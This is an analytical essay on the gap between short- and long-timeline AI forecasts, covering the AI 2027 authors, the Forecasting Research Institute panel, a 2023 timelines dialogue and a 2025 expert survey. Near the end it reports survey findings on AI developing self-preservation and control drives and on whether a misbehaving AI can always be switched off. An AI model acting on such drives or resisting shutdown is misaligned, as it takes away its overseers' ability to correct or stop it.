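Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. The main milestone for their group, the AI Futures Project, is the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, gives medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, reports that the group's timelines have become slightly shorter.

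Both men gave dates for AGI in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote with three people from outside their project, two of whom expect much slower change. The paper defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, but faster and more cheaply.

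The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its AGI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. (A footnote in the same post gives a stricter definition, under which the AI must beat the top human performance on most such tasks.)

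| Forecaster | When asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | Strong AGI | Median 2030 |
| Lifland | November 2025 | Strong AGI | Median 2035 |
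| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The choice of milestone explains only a small part of the gap. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder in late 2029 and Lifland expected it in early 2032. Both expected strong AGI at most about three years after their Automated Coder dates. Their AGI dates are still 15 to 20 years earlier than the experts' date of 2050, even though strong AGI has to match top humans and the Institute's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile.

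Both camps also attach conditions that make their dates earlier. The experts' median is 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, which they think is 80% likely. Without that condition, their median is the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That year is around 2057, because they gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The AI Futures Project's forecasters assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. According to the August update, this had been unclear. The project's supporting material implied that its forecasters allowed for such slowdowns, but some of them were explicitly assuming there would be none. Before that update, anyone trying to predict the group's median couldn't have known exactly what the group was forecasting.

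The Institute's question asks when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2032, followed by ten years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2042. Such questions are easy to mishandle. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its first report on the panel after a blogger found an error involving a question that asked people to predict others' judgments.

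The two camps may be forecasting different events, which could therefore account for several years of the gap, and perhaps more if people expect a long argument over what counts as AGI. The simplest way to measure this is to have each camp answer the other's question.

Superforecasters' estimates can depend heavily on which event they are asked about. In 2022, they gave a 50% chance that what the organisers called "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as either cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070.

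Those answers are also a poor guide to what superforecasters think now. The 2026 panel's figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, and its superforecasters expect AGI slightly sooner than its experts do. The definitions differ, so comparing the figures doesn't show exactly how far opinions have moved. But a short-timeline forecaster who still relies on the 13% figure would probably predict superforecasters' current views badly.

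### Three forecasters explain themselves

In November 2023, Habryka published *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue he moderated between Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends). He asked them when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

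Kokotajlo began by admitting that he didn't understand Erdil's views very well yet. Another participant guessed that Erdil relied on rules of thumb, such as looking at financial markets, where investors didn't seem to expect AGI soon. Erdil replied that he gave this little weight, because it is hard to know what prices would look like if investors did expect it.

Erdil's actual reason concerned the kind of model that Kokotajlo and Cotra used, which estimates how much computing power AGI needs and when companies will have it. He gave a 50% chance that such a model captured all or most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. If the model was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Another participant restated this, and Erdil called the summary "basically right". He added that uncertainty alone doesn't push a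 forecast later, and that without a concrete plan for building AGI he would assume the long timescales typical of such technologies.

Someone who knew only Erdil's median could easily have missed this. If he thinks Cotra's kind of model has a 50% chance of being right, and that model implies a 50% chance of automation within 13 years, he should put the chance of automation within 13 years at 25% or more, which is high for someone whose median is 40 years away. Persuading him that the model is sound would remove most of his disagreement with Cotra, so the model's soundness is a crux for him.

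Kokotajlo also restated a view correctly when he suggested that the other two would allow for unexpected delays by multiplying their timelines, whereas he would add about three years. One of them confirmed this. Kokotajlo then explained that delays spoil forecasts built from a series of planned steps, but not forecasts that extend a trend. For example, although projects usually run late, nobody halves the slope of a graph of progress in computer chips to allow for that.

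A participant also wrongly assumed that Cotra expected AI to become good at transferring skills to very different tasks within a few years. For example, an AI trained on other kinds of video game might be able to play a first-person shooter decently after an hour. Cotra leaned slightly towards thinking this wouldn't happen, which the participant found "really surprising". Erdil didn't expect a large improvement in transfer either, which was one of his main reasons for expecting slow change. But Cotra thought companies could train AI directly to do AI research, so it could speed up that research without transferring skills as people do. Cotra and Erdil would therefore have appeared to agree in a survey that covered only whether transfer would improve.

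### What conditional forecasts exposed

Kokotajlo then wrote a scenario in six stages, ending with superintelligence in late 2026. The three forecasters estimated how likely AGI by 2027 would be if each stage happened on schedule.

| Latest stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Bigger model that also handles images and uses a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
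| General-purpose assistant that works unattended | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Model that plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions treat AI as a coworker; AI researchers' output roughly doubles | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does basically all the work of AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised Cotra. He had taken the fifth stage to mean that AI was running almost the whole company, while she thought it was doing the research under human managers. He said that on her reading he would raise his 30% slightly or not at all. His 95% came from an ambiguous sentence, which they discovered only because his answer wasn't what she had expected from him.

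At the end of their dialogue, Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo all approved Habryka's summary of it. According to the summary, if AI showed strong transfer, Erdil would move towards Cotra's timelines and Cotra would move towards Kokotajlo's, though Kokotajlo didn't consider transfer a crux for himself.

The remaining difference between Kokotajlo and Cotra may have no single crux. Cotra gave a 25% chance to his median scenario or something faster, compared with his 50%. She remarked that this amounts to one bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about. (In odds, the difference is a factor of three, or about 1.6 bits.) They agreed about most of the obstacles but not about how long each would take to overcome, so many small differences could add up to the whole gap.

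Later comments on the dialogue show how hard it can be to predict what will change an opponent's mind. In 2023, Erdil had described a likely future in which AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years and leading AI companies reached annual revenues of around $30 billion in ten years. By early 2025, both milestones looked likely to come much sooner. Erdil shortened his median only from 40 years to 30, because AI's ability to act independently and stay coherent over long tasks had improved about as fast as he had expected. An opponent who thought his timelines depended on the medal and the revenue would have expected a bigger change. Cotra's timelines shortened substantially, mainly because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected.

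Kokotajlo and Erdil also looked for an event that would move both of them. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, thought AI would probably be able to build and run most of his machine-learning experiments within 4 years. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought this would probably take more than 15. If it happened within 4 years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. Kokotajlo posted these terms in Habryka's comment section and asked Erdil whether he had summarized them accurately. The terms have the form of a double crux, although each man agreed only to move towards the other's view.

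### A summary that the other side rejected

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He attributed six theses to Narayanan and Kapoor, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has "speed limits", that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and that people can control AI without aligning it.

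Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us". They said the cruxes he identified were quite different from their own. One of his was recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and he was surprised that they had barely mentioned it. They replied that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They admitted that their essay could have been much clearer about this.

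They also objected to Alexander's response to their prediction that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. He argued that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. But they had already said they don't think biology sets the limit on human ability, because people also improve by using better tools, including AI.

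Yet Alexander got most of their conclusions right. In the same answer, they wrote that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", and that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem especially hard. He could probably have predicted most of the statements they would endorse, but he was worse at identifying which beliefs they thought mattered and why they held them.

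Narayanan and Kapoor say that people from the AI 2027 side often ask them what the world will look like in 2027. When they reply that it will look much like 2025, they are asked about 2035 or 2045 instead. They decline to write such scenarios, which they think make sense only within the other worldview. Short-timeline forecasters therefore can't be tested on predicting the pair's median date, since there is no right answer, but they could be asked to predict what evidence would change the pair's minds.

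*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, opens with Cotra restating Narayanan's argument that products such as self-driving cars have to learn from failures in real use. Developers must wait for those failures, and the public may not want to be test subjects. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would presumably count against his argument because it would not have needed the slow period of public testing.

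### Agreement about the next few years

The joint text of November 2025 grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the authors together, then wrote a first draft from his conversations with them, and the others revised it until they were satisfied it represented their views.

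All six authors thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 authors only barely agreed.

When two camps make the same near-term predictions, a forecaster can predict the other camp's answers perfectly by giving her own, so a high score on questions about 2027 would be weak evidence that she understands her opponents. The test needs questions on which the camps differ, and Kapoor and colleagues identify several.

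The camps disagree about what high benchmark scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmarks are poor measures of real work and expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that scores exaggerate usefulness but treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. They also disagree about where strong AGI can be developed. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from feedback in the real world. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

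Both camps accepted these descriptions, but each had helped to write the description of its own view. The text therefore shows that they can agree on a fair account of the dispute, but not that either could have written the other's part without help. In seeking agreement, the camps also left one difference to a footnote. The main text says that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but the footnote says the AI 2027 camp thinks it might stop being one somewhat earlier.

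### Mistakes within the short-timeline camp

People also misread forecasters whose forecasts are close to their own. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct common misunderstandings after several news articles had discussed their revised dates. In April, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's update placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After checking his own numbers, he withdrew this and said he was close to Lifland on both the Automated Coder, which he expected sooner than Lifland did, and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which he expected later.

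This commenter knew both forecasters' published views and still misjudged where he stood relative to them, at least partly because his own views weren't settled. Someone predicting the opposing camp's median forecast could be just as far off without having missed any crux.

### Familiarity with safety terms

Lack of exposure could also explain why the camps misunderstand each other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Two thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and only about 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from an AI safety fellowship. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates a response rate of 10%, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

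Participants rated how well they knew four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Those who agreed with that statement tended to be less familiar with instrumental convergence, which both groups in the 2023 study listed among the arguments for high risk. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

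The correlations between unfamiliarity and low concern are weak, though Field calls the link strong. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The safety researchers alone might account for much of that correlation, since they know the terms and are professionally concerned about the risks.

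The survey provides even less evidence about timelines. Its questions covered when people thought AGI *should* be built, not when they expected it. The closest item to a forecast was the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which combines a belief about timing with a judgment about priorities. About 42% agreed. Agreement did not correlate significantly with familiarity with "alignment" or "instrumental convergence", but it did correlate at 0.28 with knowing about Markov random fields, a technical topic in machine learning. It isn't safe to infer from this that short timelines come from ignorance of machine learning, or to use the same reasoning to blame scepticism on ignorance of safety research.

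Knowing a term is different from understanding a view. Only 21% of participants knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well (the abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it), and 63% had at most heard of it. But 51% agreed that advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what the term means, so some participants had evidently accepted the idea without knowing the term well.

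Someone can also know a term and still misunderstand the people who use it. A long-timeline forecaster might define instrumental convergence correctly but wrongly assume that Cotra expects AGI soon because she thinks AI will learn new skills as easily as people do. In the survey, that forecaster would count as familiar with the other side's ideas, despite making the same mistake about Cotra as the participant in the 2023 dialogue.
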